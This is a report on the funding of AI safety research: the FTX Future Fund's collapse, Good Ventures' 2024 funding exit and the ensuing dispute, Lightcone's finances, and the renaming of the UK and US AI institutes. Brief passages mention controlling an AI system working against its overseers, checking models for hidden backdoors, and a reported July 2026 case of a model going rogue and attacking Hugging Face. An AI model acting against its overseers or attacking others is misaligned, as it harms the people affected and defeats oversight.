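Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. In late February 2022, FTX's charitable foundation opened the Future Fund to improve humanity's long-term prospects. By mid-2022, the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. AI accounted for 76 of these, worth about $20 million.

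The total for AI safety was probably somewhat higher by the time FTX failed. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* puts the amount earmarked for AI safety at $30 million. The article also lists $500 million for the AI company Anthropic, but that was an investment, not a grant.

The Future Fund experimented with giving money away quickly. It gave more than 100 people, called regrantors, budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars to spend on projects they knew about. The fund's staff checked each proposal mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually answered within 72 hours. Sixty of the fund's 76 AI grants came through regrantors.

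Many of the recipients were individuals. Nearly half of the fund's grants were for less than $50,000, and together these came to only about $2 million. *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*, an essay by one recipient, mentions that regrantors supported many independent AI safety researchers. Tham and colleagues found that people in laboratories with a single grant were the most easily lost. Independent researchers are in an even weaker position, because they have no department to pay their salaries between grants.

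When FTX went bankrupt, people still waiting for promised grants had to find the money elsewhere. Those who had already received grants worried that much of the money might have belonged to FTX's customers. The fraud, of which a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried, also made FTX a tainted donor.

### Clawbacks and lost grants

A bankrupt donor's estate may be able to claw back a donation because the charity gave the donor nothing of equal value in return. The charity may have to repay the money even if it acted honestly and spent every dollar on its mission.

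The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit, had received $1.25 million from FTX. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), ARC announced that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, regardless of who legally owned it, and that it would set aside the full amount. It called this an easy decision because it had spent little of the money and had other supporters who were happy to replace it. It thought the moral question was harder for groups that had already spent their grants and would find it harder to raise more. By 2024, ARC had returned the grant to the estate, minus legal and administrative costs.

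The estate also looked into $6.5 million paid to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that has compared AI's risks to those of pandemics and nuclear war, according to Cointelegraph's *FTX probes $6.5M in payments to AI safety group amid clawback crusade*.

Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, was more exposed to FTX's bankruptcy than the Alignment Research Center. Lightcone runs LessWrong, a discussion site where much early thinking about AI risk appeared, and the AI Alignment Forum, where researchers publish and criticize each other's work. Lightcone had received about $5 million from FTX. *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?* lists Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as its other main funders. Lightcone's head, Oliver Habryka, complained that bankruptcy law treats nonprofits badly, and pointed out that some judges had said the same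 while ruling against nonprofits.

Lightcone also closed a program after the collapse, for reasons beyond losing a funder. On March 24, 2023, it shut its shared offices for people working on AI safety and related causes, which had cost about $3 million in 2022. According to the closing announcement, quoted in *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*, Habryka had opened the offices assuming that the community around effective altruism and AI alignment was roughly on track to solve important problems. He had begun to doubt this before FTX failed, and the collapse made him doubt it much more.

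Lightcone was also short of money and was trying to raise $3 million to $6 million that year, but it kept working to provide a place for researchers to meet. It had bought a Berkeley hotel with a loan of about $16 million from Jaan Tallinn and turned it into a conference venue called Lighthaven.

These are all organizations, which leave a public record when they shrink or move. An independent researcher who expected six months of pay and took a programming job instead would leave almost no record. The Future Fund published lists of its grants, so someone could compare the recipients' later work with that of similar researchers who had other funders. Without that comparison, the collapse's effect on individual researchers is a guess, but it was probably worse than one would expect from the short list of affected institutions.

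### How the field came to depend on Good Ventures

Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, had given away more than $4 billion by the time of a Forbes article summarized in its *In the News*. Global health received the largest share. For most of this period, Open Philanthropy's staff investigated and recommended grants, and Good Ventures paid for them. According to Habryka, who received several of these grants, Good Ventures used to approve almost everything Open Philanthropy recommended.

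The Future Fund had briefly given researchers another source of funding. Moskovitz later wrote that its arrival felt like the beginning of a field with many donors, and that he became fixated on the lack of them again once it was gone. Having a second large foundation in the field had not protected his reputation, and FTX's failure damaged it. He complained that outsiders now saw him as a follower of Bankman-Fried's worldview.

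Habryka partly blames Open Philanthropy for the shortage of other donors. He had worked on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and then on Lightspeed Grants, a program meant to help new donors give to important causes. He said that Open Philanthropy's staff discouraged both projects and declined to pay for Lightspeed's development, but he conceded that it was "not a crazy decision" to leave these costs to Tallinn, who was already a donor. Moskovitz replied that he regretted the lost time and accepted much of the responsibility.

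### The exit of June 2024

In June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes" and, by default, would not enter new causes in the near term. The sub-causes made up less than 5 percent of its annual giving and less than 10 percent of any one area. The foundation said it had expanded too fast, and that each new subject took up more of its leaders' time and energy than planned. It apologized to the grantees and told them the decision did not reflect the value of their work. It also stressed that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made the decision.

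This was therefore a funder exit, and a small one for Good Ventures. Habryka put the foundation's giving through Open Philanthropy at about $600 million a year, so 5 percent would be at most $30 million. But that percentage is a poor guide to the harm, because a subject that receives a tiny share of a funder's budget can still get most of its money from that funder.

Good Ventures did not publish a list of the areas it was leaving. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, gave one example, digital minds research. Grantees, staff and commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Berger had posted the news, gradually revealed the rest. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI policy at Open Philanthropy, confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy. A comment in *Has your organisation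 lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, apparently from the staff of Rethink Priorities, a research group, described losing support for work on animals.

| Subject | How well established |
|---|---|
| Digital minds research | Open Philanthropy confirmed it |
| Some right-of-center AI policy | Open Philanthropy's Muehlhauser confirmed it |
| Macrostrategy and futurism, the study of humanity's long-term prospects | Open Philanthropy implied it in 2025, when Good Ventures eased its limits |
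| Farmed insects, shrimp and other invertebrates | A grantee reported it, and Moskovitz gave insects as an example of work he was unsure about |
| Wild animal welfare | A grantee and forum commenters reported it |
| Building the rationalist community | Habryka reported it, and Moskovitz confirmed that he was withdrawing from the community |
| Gene editing | One forum commenter reported it |

The *rationalist community* formed around LessWrong. Its members try to reason more accurately, and many worried about AI long before most researchers did.

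Berger described digital minds research as a possible new area that his staff had wanted to explore but Good Ventures would not fund, so this was not strictly an exit. Existing research could still suffer, because people had reason to expect the money and might have planned for it. In farm animal welfare, the money from the abandoned subjects went to other work on farm animals, so there was a selection effect even though the total budget stayed the same.

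Several people on the forum asked for the missing list, since other donors could not fill gaps they did not know about. Without it, researchers also had to guess whether their own subject was now unwelcome, much as CDC officials had to guess about gun studies after 1996.

### Moskovitz's reasons

Moskovitz spent hours answering critics under Berger's post. He later deleted his account, so the forum now shows his comments there as anonymous. A saved copy of his user page and other people's quotations still link the main comments to him.

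One reason was Moskovitz's limited energy. He wrote that he spent some of it on nearly every cause he funded, and that this was harder when he lacked conviction. He worried about retribution for his U.S. political work, but he believed in that work and put up with the worry. Insect welfare cost little money, but after long thought he was still not convinced it was a better use of his effort than helping chickens, cows or pigs. There were also more and more small areas like it. He said he had deferred to others for a long time, "until it became too much."

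He also felt responsible for what his money funded. He did not want to see someone he loathed given a platform, "only to discover I paid for the platform." He said this mattered to him apart from any damage to his reputation.

Some commenters suggested that Good Ventures could give a large sum to an independent body and let it choose the grants. An anonymous reply, almost certainly from Moskovitz, said he had once proposed this himself and his team had called it naive. In 2019 the foundation had supported a group that later, in unrelated work, backed Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney. Many people in the city blamed the donors anyway, and a public clarification barely helped.

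Moskovitz said Good Ventures cut the areas that combined "low conviction" with "highest pain potential". By his account, neither was enough on its own to justify a cut. Good Ventures kept funding AI safety, which brought him plenty of criticism, because he believed in it.

Many readers concluded that Moskovitz was protecting his reputation. He objected to this several times, and a commenter collected his objections under the LessWrong post for *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, a 2025 podcast about the dispute. Moskovitz called "PR risk" an "unnecessarily narrow mental frame" and listed energy, attention, stress and political influence as resources more limited than money.

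Moskovitz was partly responsible for the confusion. Habryka had guessed that the cuts had to do with Moskovitz and Tuna's public reputation, or with "weird" subjects that might place more burdens on them. Moskovitz answered that this was basically right, and added that the wider movement was burdened too. He wrote that digital minds research might lead people to think that worries about AI were all about machines becoming conscious and turning on us, as in the *Terminator* films. He later withdrew his agreement because readers had misunderstood what he was agreeing to. He had taken Habryka's comment about "weird" subjects to cover burdens other than damage to reputation.

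Reputation is still part of the explanation despite the withdrawal. In another comment, Moskovitz wrote that he could not separate himself from responsibility for his grantees, "reputationally or otherwise". His *Terminator* example is also about how the public would see AI safety, if not how it would see him. The fairest reading is that reputation was one concern among several and that he resented people ignoring the others.

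One commenter raised a good objection to explaining the cuts by bad publicity alone. Most of the recent hostile press about effective altruism had concerned FTX and fears of AI catastrophe, and Good Ventures was still funding work on AI catastrophe. Hardly any of that press had mentioned shrimp or digital minds. If Moskovitz only wanted fewer hostile articles, he cut the wrong things, although he could still have feared future articles about the subjects he dropped.

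The break with the rationalists may also reflect moral disagreement, which need not involve fear of controversy. A commenter in the thread on lost funding argued that the real issue was that the community attracted people with racist views, and pointed to the choice of speakers at Manifest, a forecasting conference. Moskovitz objected to the rationalist habit of "decoupling", judging a person's claim on one subject separately from their views on others. He thought this had made room for fringe opinions, including at events the rationalists did not run. He wrote that he could not choose the movement's norms, "but I can control whether I fuel it."

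### Habryka's account

Habryka gave his fullest account in *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), an interview by Elizabeth Van Nostrand and Timothy Telleen-Lawton. He said that Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation in mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this severely restricted what Open Philanthropy could support. According to Habryka, a good project then had to pose an *obviously* low risk to the donors' reputation, not just a low one, because the staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

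The hosts acknowledged that the episode was one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to record a reply but sent a written one, which the hosts read out at the end.

No one else has confirmed the rule in those words, but Berger's announcement supports part of it. He wrote that Open Philanthropy would set a higher bar for recommending grants that might use up Good Ventures' limited attention. Staff who apply that bar will drop some projects the donors would have accepted, because explaining them would take too long. The real cut could therefore have been larger than the 5 percent Good Ventures announced. Nobody outside Open Philanthropy can measure the difference, since it consists of recommendations the staff never made.

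Habryka also accused Good Ventures of running a blacklist. From an email he had received and what he had heard from others, he concluded that the foundation was excluding particular methods, associations and conclusions as well as funding fewer subjects, even when the people involved shared its goal of reducing the risks from AI. He argued that Lightcone plainly worked on AI safety and still could not get a grant.

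Moskovitz at first took this as an accusation of lying, but his explanation confirmed much of what Habryka had described. He wrote that Good Ventures had started with a "scalpel", but this had not worked because he could not predict which grants he would later regret. He did not have time to get to know everyone in the community and did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgment enough. He had therefore decided that "broad strokes" were necessary, even if they meant giving up some valuable work. Habryka accepted this explanation and agreed that nobody had lied.

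By the end of the exchange, they disagreed more about whether Good Ventures had acted sensibly than about what it had done. A rule that excludes a community's projects without looking at each one is guilt by association. Moskovitz defended the rule by saying he could no longer look at each project.

Habryka argued that funders should judge a project by its effect on AI risk, and that AI risk is too complicated for anyone to decide in advance which conclusions researchers may reach. He gave digital minds as an example. Researchers trying to control an AI system that may be working against them might want to know whether it has preferences and whether they could make a deal with it. Another commenter in the thread made a similar case for offering AI systems something in return for revealing that they are misaligned. These are practical reasons to fund research on digital minds, separate from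 the moral question of whether an AI can suffer.

The two men also disagreed about what attracts new donors. Habryka thought that unusual research had drawn in some of the field's other large donors, including Tallinn and the cryptocurrency entrepreneurs Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, and that dropping it would drive such people away. Moskovitz found this implausible. He had watched the movement become less appealing to other funders as it grew, and suspected that a different movement could have built a much larger coalition. Both could be right, each about different donors. Current AI safety donors are a poor sample for testing Moskovitz's view, because people put off by the unusual research never became donors.

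Moskovitz conceded that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions." He was relying on Habryka's impression of Open Philanthropy's staff, whom Moskovitz rarely saw in person. He said he had not intended the effect and would try to reduce it.

### The dispute over right-of-center policy

Habryka also claimed that Open Philanthropy avoided AI policy work that was even slightly right of center. Muehlhauser called this far from the truth. He wrote that Good Ventures had fuzzy limits on some kinds of advocacy but funded plenty of work that involved talking to Republicans. When Good Ventures would not fund a project, his team could recommend it to other donors, who had millions and perhaps tens of millions of dollars available. He said his team had looked for such projects for years and found few that were good enough.

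Habryka replied that the other donors turned down most of what Open Philanthropy sent them. He also suspected that people with good ideas stayed away because they had heard that the largest funder was not interested. If so, this chilling effect could produce the shortage of projects that Muehlhauser described. Muehlhauser's team would see few good applications whether good ideas were scarce or people with good ideas weren't applying, so his experience can't show which is true.

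One commenter pointed out that in 2021 Open Philanthropy supported a criminal justice center at the American Conservative Union. That support was for work on a different subject and came before the change at Good Ventures, so it shows only that Open Philanthropy had no long-standing rule against funding conservative groups.

Habryka and Muehlhauser also argued about how much the other donors mattered. Habryka estimated that Good Ventures supplied at least 95 percent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, which Muehlhauser denied. Open Philanthropy later put the share from other donors at about 15 percent for 2024, so Habryka's figure was too high by ordinary accounting. But he had meant to count only money that would not have been given without Open Philanthropy. That method gives the other donors a lower share but is much harder to check.

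The 15 percent is weak evidence about AI safety in any case. The largest joint project that year was a four-year, $104 million fund to reduce lead poisoning in poorer countries, and that money does not replace funding withdrawn from digital minds research. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its partners had their own causes and that it could not treat their money as interchangeable.

### Lightcone after the exit

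Lightcone's losses began before June 2024. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure general support* (2023) records a grant of $2.96 million over two years. Most of it was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, but $370,000 was an "exit grant" for everything else Lightcone did. Habryka recalled that after six months of delay, and before he had finished explaining what his other projects would cost, the staff told him they would not fund them. The refusal seems to reflect, at least partly, Open Philanthropy's own judgment of those projects, so Moskovitz's later decision can't have caused all of Lightcone's losses.

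Good Ventures' later decision ended the rest of the funding. Pollock's *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us about the effective altruism community's ecosystem and funding* quotes Habryka as saying that Open Philanthropy could not use Good Ventures' money for a project involved in almost any amount of "rationality community building", even if that was a small part of the project and there was a strong case for the rest. Habryka also said that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety staff still thought LessWrong was well worth funding, and Moskovitz agreed that many of the staff probably sided with Habryka.

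With FTX also gone, Lightcone had lost two of its three largest funders, according to another passage Pollock quotes. In late 2024 Lightcone published *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*, an appeal for donations. It needed about $3 million for the next twelve months and had around $200,000 in the bank. Open Philanthropy's last grants had averaged about $1.5 million a year, about half of what Lightcone now needed.

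The appeal worked. In 2025 Lightcone spent $3.1 million more than its projects earned, and donations covered almost exactly that amount. The Survival and Flourishing Fund still helped, but most of the money now came from private individuals, many of whom used the website or the venue. Few research programs could find this kind of support, because an institute that publishes technical papers for a few dozen specialists does not have thousands of regular readers to ask.

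Lightcone's funding was also precarious. In December 2025, Habryka (2025) launched another appeal, *Toss a bitcoin to your Lightcone*, which attributed the large funders' absence to political constraints on them. Lightcone needed about $2 million for 2026 and was likely to close if it could not raise $1.4 million. These appeals also take time. Habryka, who also ran the organization, wrote almost 15,000 words for the 2025 one.

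### Who paid for digital minds and animal research

Good Ventures had funded much of Rethink Priorities' recent work on invertebrates and wild animals, including studies of farmed shrimp and insects. After Good Ventures withdrew, McCaleb's foundation, the Navigation Fund, agreed to support the insect work through 2026. A few months later, Rethink Priorities reported that its other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding. In Habryka's view, McCaleb was one of the donors who had come to the movement because of its unusual research. His foundation's support for the insect work fits that view, although one grant is weak evidence about why anyone became a donor.

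The loss in digital minds research is harder to measure. The Rethink Priorities comment estimated that the group had lost significant funding for work on digital sentience because of the change, but called the estimate speculative. Donors it did not name had replaced some of the money, but none had made a long-term commitment. Since Good Ventures had never opened a program on the subject, most of the loss was probably funding growth that researchers were hoping for.

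Moskovitz wanted someone else to pay for this research. He wrote that it needed little money at this stage, and that he considered digital minds worthy of moral concern. He hoped for a funder who would also explain the subject to the public, since AI safety already took up all his attention. But one commenter doubted that a new donor would be as careful. A funder with less at stake in AI safety has less reason to worry about embarrassing it, so more donors might bring more bad publicity.

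Public funders continued to support related research on consciousness, such as Anil Seth's at Sussex, but this did not replace a program on whether AI systems have interests.

### The partial reversal and the position in 2026

On October 1, 2025, Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures would now consider its recommendations on digital minds. The foundation would also look at a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work and at a couple of smaller areas, such as macrostrategy and futurism, case by case. Open Philanthropy had not yet decided where digital minds grants would fit or whether to invite applications. It did not consider the change very large, because it could already take many projects to other donors.

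The announcement gave no reason for the reversal. Moskovitz had used digital minds research to illustrate how a subject could give people the wrong idea about AI safety, yet it was one of the first subjects to return. The announcement did not name invertebrates, wild animals or the rationalist community. He had said he was unconvinced about insects, and he had objected to the rationalists' norms. This pattern suggests that conviction mattered at least as much as reputation. The evidence isn't decisive, because talk of AI consciousness may also have come to seem less strange by 2025.

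More than fifteen months passed between the two announcements. Tham and colleagues found that much shorter gaps did lasting harm, so some people had probably left before the money was available again. In a small field, two or three departures might not show in the publication record for years.

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving the next month. Good Ventures still distributes its grants in partnership with Coefficient Giving, according to the OECD's *Development Co‑operation Profiles*. Moskovitz had said his apparent power came from the lack of other donors rather than formal control, and he had offered to leave the board. By that reasoning, he still has most of the power, since other donors supplied only about a fifth of the money in 2025.

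Outsiders cannot easily check how much digital minds research Good Ventures has funded since the reversal. Good Ventures' own grants should appear in its database. But Open Philanthropy's database generally left out grants it had arranged for other donors, so an outsider who found no digital minds grants there could not tell whether another donor was funding the research or nobody was. In 2025, Open Philanthropy was also considering whether to retire its database.

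Moskovitz has also begun to fund grants that other people choose, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Chen describes Habryka's plan for a better version of the system that the Survival and Flourishing Fund uses to combine its evaluators' judgments. Lightcone Commons probably grew out of that plan. If so, Moskovitz is now giving money through a project of the man who accused him of running a blacklist. But Good Ventures has not announced that it has lifted the limits on Lightcone itself.

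A second funder may have the same scruples as the first. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has long supported Lightcone and other rationalist projects, but it withdrew John Wentworth's grant recommendation over his public statements. Nothing connects Moskovitz to that decision.

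## Government AI institutes that dropped the word safety

Good Ventures never published a list of the subjects it had dropped, but governments tend to announce such changes. In 2025 Britain and the United States renamed the public institutes that test advanced AI models. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on February 14, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on June 3. Neither institute closed. They may have only relabeled their work, as many sex researchers on the 2003 list did, or their research may have changed too.

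"Safety" had become an awkward word by then. Fortune (2025) reported that US Vice President JD Vance called for less regulation at an AI summit in Paris that February, and that neither the US nor the UK signed the declaration on responsible AI. The American institute also faced staff cuts. Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported that a former senior Commerce Department employee said being "allergic" to the word might have no short-term effect, but worried that the government would lose sight of what the most powerful models could do.

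### Britain's new name

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the British name change at the Munich Security Conference, days after the Paris summit. The institute would concentrate on security risks, such as AI that helps people make chemical or biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or commit fraud. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. But Kyle also said the institute's work "won't change".

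Both statements can be true only if the institute had never done much work on bias. Kyle took that position ten days later in a statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), writing that the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". But as eWeek pointed out, the institute's stated goal when the government launched it in November 2023 was to explore all the risks of AI, including social harms. The government therefore did narrow the official remit, even if the institute's scientists had spent little time on bias.

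In a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that other parts of his department dealt with bias. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing bias and discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance, which is meant to help the economy adopt AI responsibly. He mentioned no new money or staff for either. Supporting solutions to bias is also a poor substitute for testing the newest models for it, which the institute was well placed to do because it worked closely with the companies that build them.

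Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Other critics objected more to the UK institute's new military connections, as it was to work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* warned that using advanced models for defense creates its own security risks because the models are vulnerable to cyberattack.

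The institute also set up a new criminal misuse team with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The team's subjects included the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their makers had released them openly.

Kyle may have chosen the new name partly to please Washington, but the main evidence for this is the timing. He said the change matched what the public expected of such an institute.

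### British money for alignment

Kyle's February 14 announcement was about people misusing AI. It didn't mention AI systems that might act against their users' wishes, but he raised that possibility in his letter to Onwurah. Citing an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, he wrote that risks might also come "from the models themselves" and that Britain must not ignore them. Alignment therefore stayed within the institute's remit.

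On July 30, 2025, the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers, according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*. The fund started with £15 million (about $20 million), according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. By February 2026 it had more than £27 million and had awarded its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That is an average of about £450,000 per project. The fund offers researchers up to £1 million.

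The £27 million fund (about $36 million at Transformer's exchange rate) is large for a government program in this field, but it is roughly a tenth of what Coefficient Giving, the main private donor, committed to technical AI safety and related work in 2025.

Some of this money is private. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, and the other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, several philanthropic funders and public bodies in Canada and Australia. Having so many backers makes the fund less likely to collapse if one leaves. But the institute evaluates AI companies' models, and accepting their money for grants gives it another reason to stay on good terms with them.

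The AI Security Institute has kept doing its own alignment research, and in December 2026 it was still publishing evaluations of how well aligned AI models are. It also still uses the word "safety" in *Grants*, which describes the subject of its funding as "AI security and safety".

The British change was therefore mostly a change of name. The institute kept its work on weapons and cyberattacks, and its alignment work grew, but the government removed bias from its remit. It's unclear whether the new name helped alignment research. Ministers may have been more willing to fund "security", but private funding for alignment was also growing in 2025, and the institute might have launched the same fund under its old name. Kyle's statements gave no staff or budget figures for individual teams. Comparing those figures from before and after February 2025 would show how much work on social harms the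 institute gave up.

### The American instructions of March 2025

The American institute belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. NIST also ran a consortium that grew to about 280 companies, universities and other organizations. When NIST founded the consortium in 2023, the group's stated purpose was to promote "safe and trustworthy AI".

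In January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against "ideological bias" in AI. In early March, NIST sent consortium members a revised research agreement, according to Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*. The new agreement reportedly instructed scientists working with the institute to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives. The earlier agreement had encouraged them to find and fix models that discriminated by race, gender, age or wealth.

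Biometric Update did not explain how it knew what the agreement contained. In April, Whitford (2025) reported in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that the order against ideological bias had begun to reach NIST's scientists and outside partners. This is consistent with Biometric Update's story but doesn't confirm the agreement's wording.

The consortium's calls for members are better evidence. In 2023 NIST asked for expertise in safety, fairness, trustworthy and responsible AI, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and the social side of technology. By October 2026 NIST had dropped all of these and added "security vulnerabilities". It still asked for expertise in explainability and interpretability, which matter a great deal to alignment.

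The terms did disappear, but the list doesn't show whether this happened in March 2025. NIST could have removed some of the terms in May 2026, when it reorganized the consortium and asked existing members to sign another amendment. The instructions are plausible and fairly well supported, but the evidence for their exact wording still comes from press reports.

A later, public order is much better documented. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to managing AI risks, as Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* described. The order did not mention safety.

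Consortium members contribute their own expertise, data and facilities, so the change in the agreement did not by itself take away anyone's grant. Members could still study fairness with other funding, but they could no longer expect NIST's help in turning the results into national standards.

### What the American center was told to do

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in June 2025 that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists no research that the center would stop and, unlike the British announcement, doesn't mention bias. It isn't clear which limits Lutnick meant, because the old institute had no power to regulate companies. NIST had tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models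 under agreements with the companies and planned to suggest safety improvements.

The renamed center kept that kind of testing. Lutnick's department told it to make voluntary agreements with developers and to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The department also told it to compare American models with rival countries' models and check foreign ones for hidden backdoors. Some of its other tasks were closer to trade policy, such as opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and helping the United States dominate international AI standards.

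Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the center as continuing the institute's core mission. Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a shift from long-term risks and public accountability toward speed and global competition. The testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers fits MacKenzie's view, but most of the rest of the list fits Carvao's.

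### Budget and staff

The center's budget stayed the same after its name changed. It received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, as it had in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. U.S. House members (2026), in a letter asking for more support, also put the center's funding at $10 million, part of $55 million for NIST's AI research.

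The administration then asked to raise the center's budget from $11 million to $28 million for 2027 (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). The same request would cut NIST as a whole by about 28 percent, not counting projects that individual members of Congress had added. The center was therefore among the few parts of the agency that the White House wanted to expand. Jay Obernolte, a Republican representative from California who sponsored a bill to make the center permanent, thought it would eventually need about $100 million a year.

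Keeping leaders has been harder. The old institute's director left in early 2025. Chris Fall, a later head of the renamed center, resigned in July 2026 after three months, and NIST's director took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that the government struggled to recruit people who could earn far more at private companies.

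### Bias without discrimination

NIST dropped "Safety" from the consortium's name in May 2026 and announced six task groups. One was restarting earlier work on chemical and biological security. Another, the Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations group, still has "bias" in its title.

This second group does not appear to study discrimination. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, it works with the US intelligence services' research agency on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack, so that intelligence analysts can rely on language models. This is the reverse of relabeling, because a word survived but the research it usually describes did not. The group can also study misinformation, although the administration wanted that word out of NIST's risk guide and the National Science Foundation had cancelled grants on the subject.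 The intelligence agency's interest may make the subject more acceptable.

Outsiders can't easily judge how much consortium research was lost. NIST had never published records of the group's meetings or achievements, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. NIST said much of the previous work would continue, but it expected activities to "resume in earnest" only in August 2026, which suggests little had been happening. Members may now describe their role publicly only in a statement NIST has written, and must send NIST any planned opinion article for approval.

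### The end of public results

The center continued to publish for about a year after its renaming. In September 2025 and May 2026, it released evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, including findings about their security weaknesses. In June 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was restricting the center. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, responded with a letter asking Kratsios and another White House official to let the center publish its research as far as possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that open results helped other researchers and made businesses aware of unsafe Chinese models.

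By November the center had stopped publishing its research and still had no permanent leader (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, 2026). The administration had also asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026), which raised doubts about their independence.

Secrecy explains this better than hostility to the word "safety". On June 2 Trump had ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of advanced models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. The center may still be doing useful tests, but outside researchers cannot check or build on results that aren't shared with them.

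The center has a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" but kept the existing legal definition, according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

The 2025 change went further. The American center kept the tests most closely related to security, but the administration removed fairness from NIST's priorities and told the center to promote American companies abroad. This was a real change of agenda, although the later loss of public results probably harmed outside researchers more.

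Alignment has no clear place in the new agenda. In July 2025 the White House called for funding similar to Britain's, according to Transformer. But NIST's plans for the center's extra money in 2027 cover cyber, chemical and biological threats, Chinese models and the general progress of AI, and do not mention alignment. The instruction to study "demonstrable" risks could have excluded alignment research in 2025, when many people still considered a loss of control over AI speculative. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone rogue and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and Obernolte told Congress that this made the center's work more urgent. The center could now study such failures under its existing instructions.

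## Which programs were lost first, and why

When the British and American governments renamed their AI institutes, they gave up work on bias and kept the tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons. In most of the other cases, too, one part of an organization's research stopped while the rest continued. The table lists all eight cases, three of them twice because different people made the decisions in each episode. "Recovery" means that similar work resumed or received new funding. The last column is a judgment of how well the evidence ties the loss to the controversy.

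| Episode | Source of controversy | Who withdrew | What stopped first | What survived | Time to recovery | Causal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun research, 1996 | Topic | The CDC, under pressure from Congress | CDC money for gun studies | Crime research and privately funded health research | 24 years until Congress set aside new money | Strong for CDC spending, weak for the number of papers |
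| Kinsey, 1954 | Topic | The Rockefeller Foundation, during a congressional inquiry | Staff and some research | The institute and its files of interviews | 3 years until a federal grant | Moderate, from the order of events |
| NIH list, 2003 | Topic | Nobody | New proposals on sensitive subjects | Every grant on the list | No money lost; nobody tracked the dropped studies | Moderate, from a survey without a control group |
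| Epstein | Donor | Harvard and other recipients | Harvard's Program for Evolutionary Dynamics | The wider field | The program never reopened | Strong, since Harvard gave its reason |
| Sackler | Donor | Universities and academies | Spending from the Academy's four funds | Consciousness research at Sussex | No gap at Sussex, about 5 years or more at the Academy | Strong for the names, weak for changes in research |
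| Federal climate research, 2025 | Topic | The Trump administration | Grants | NOAA's research office, which Congress kept | Unresolved | Strong, since officials stated their aim |
| Solar geoengineering tests | Topic | Harvard and its launch company; Alameda's city council | Outdoor tests | Computer modeling | Neither test resumed | Strong for Alameda, moderate for Harvard |
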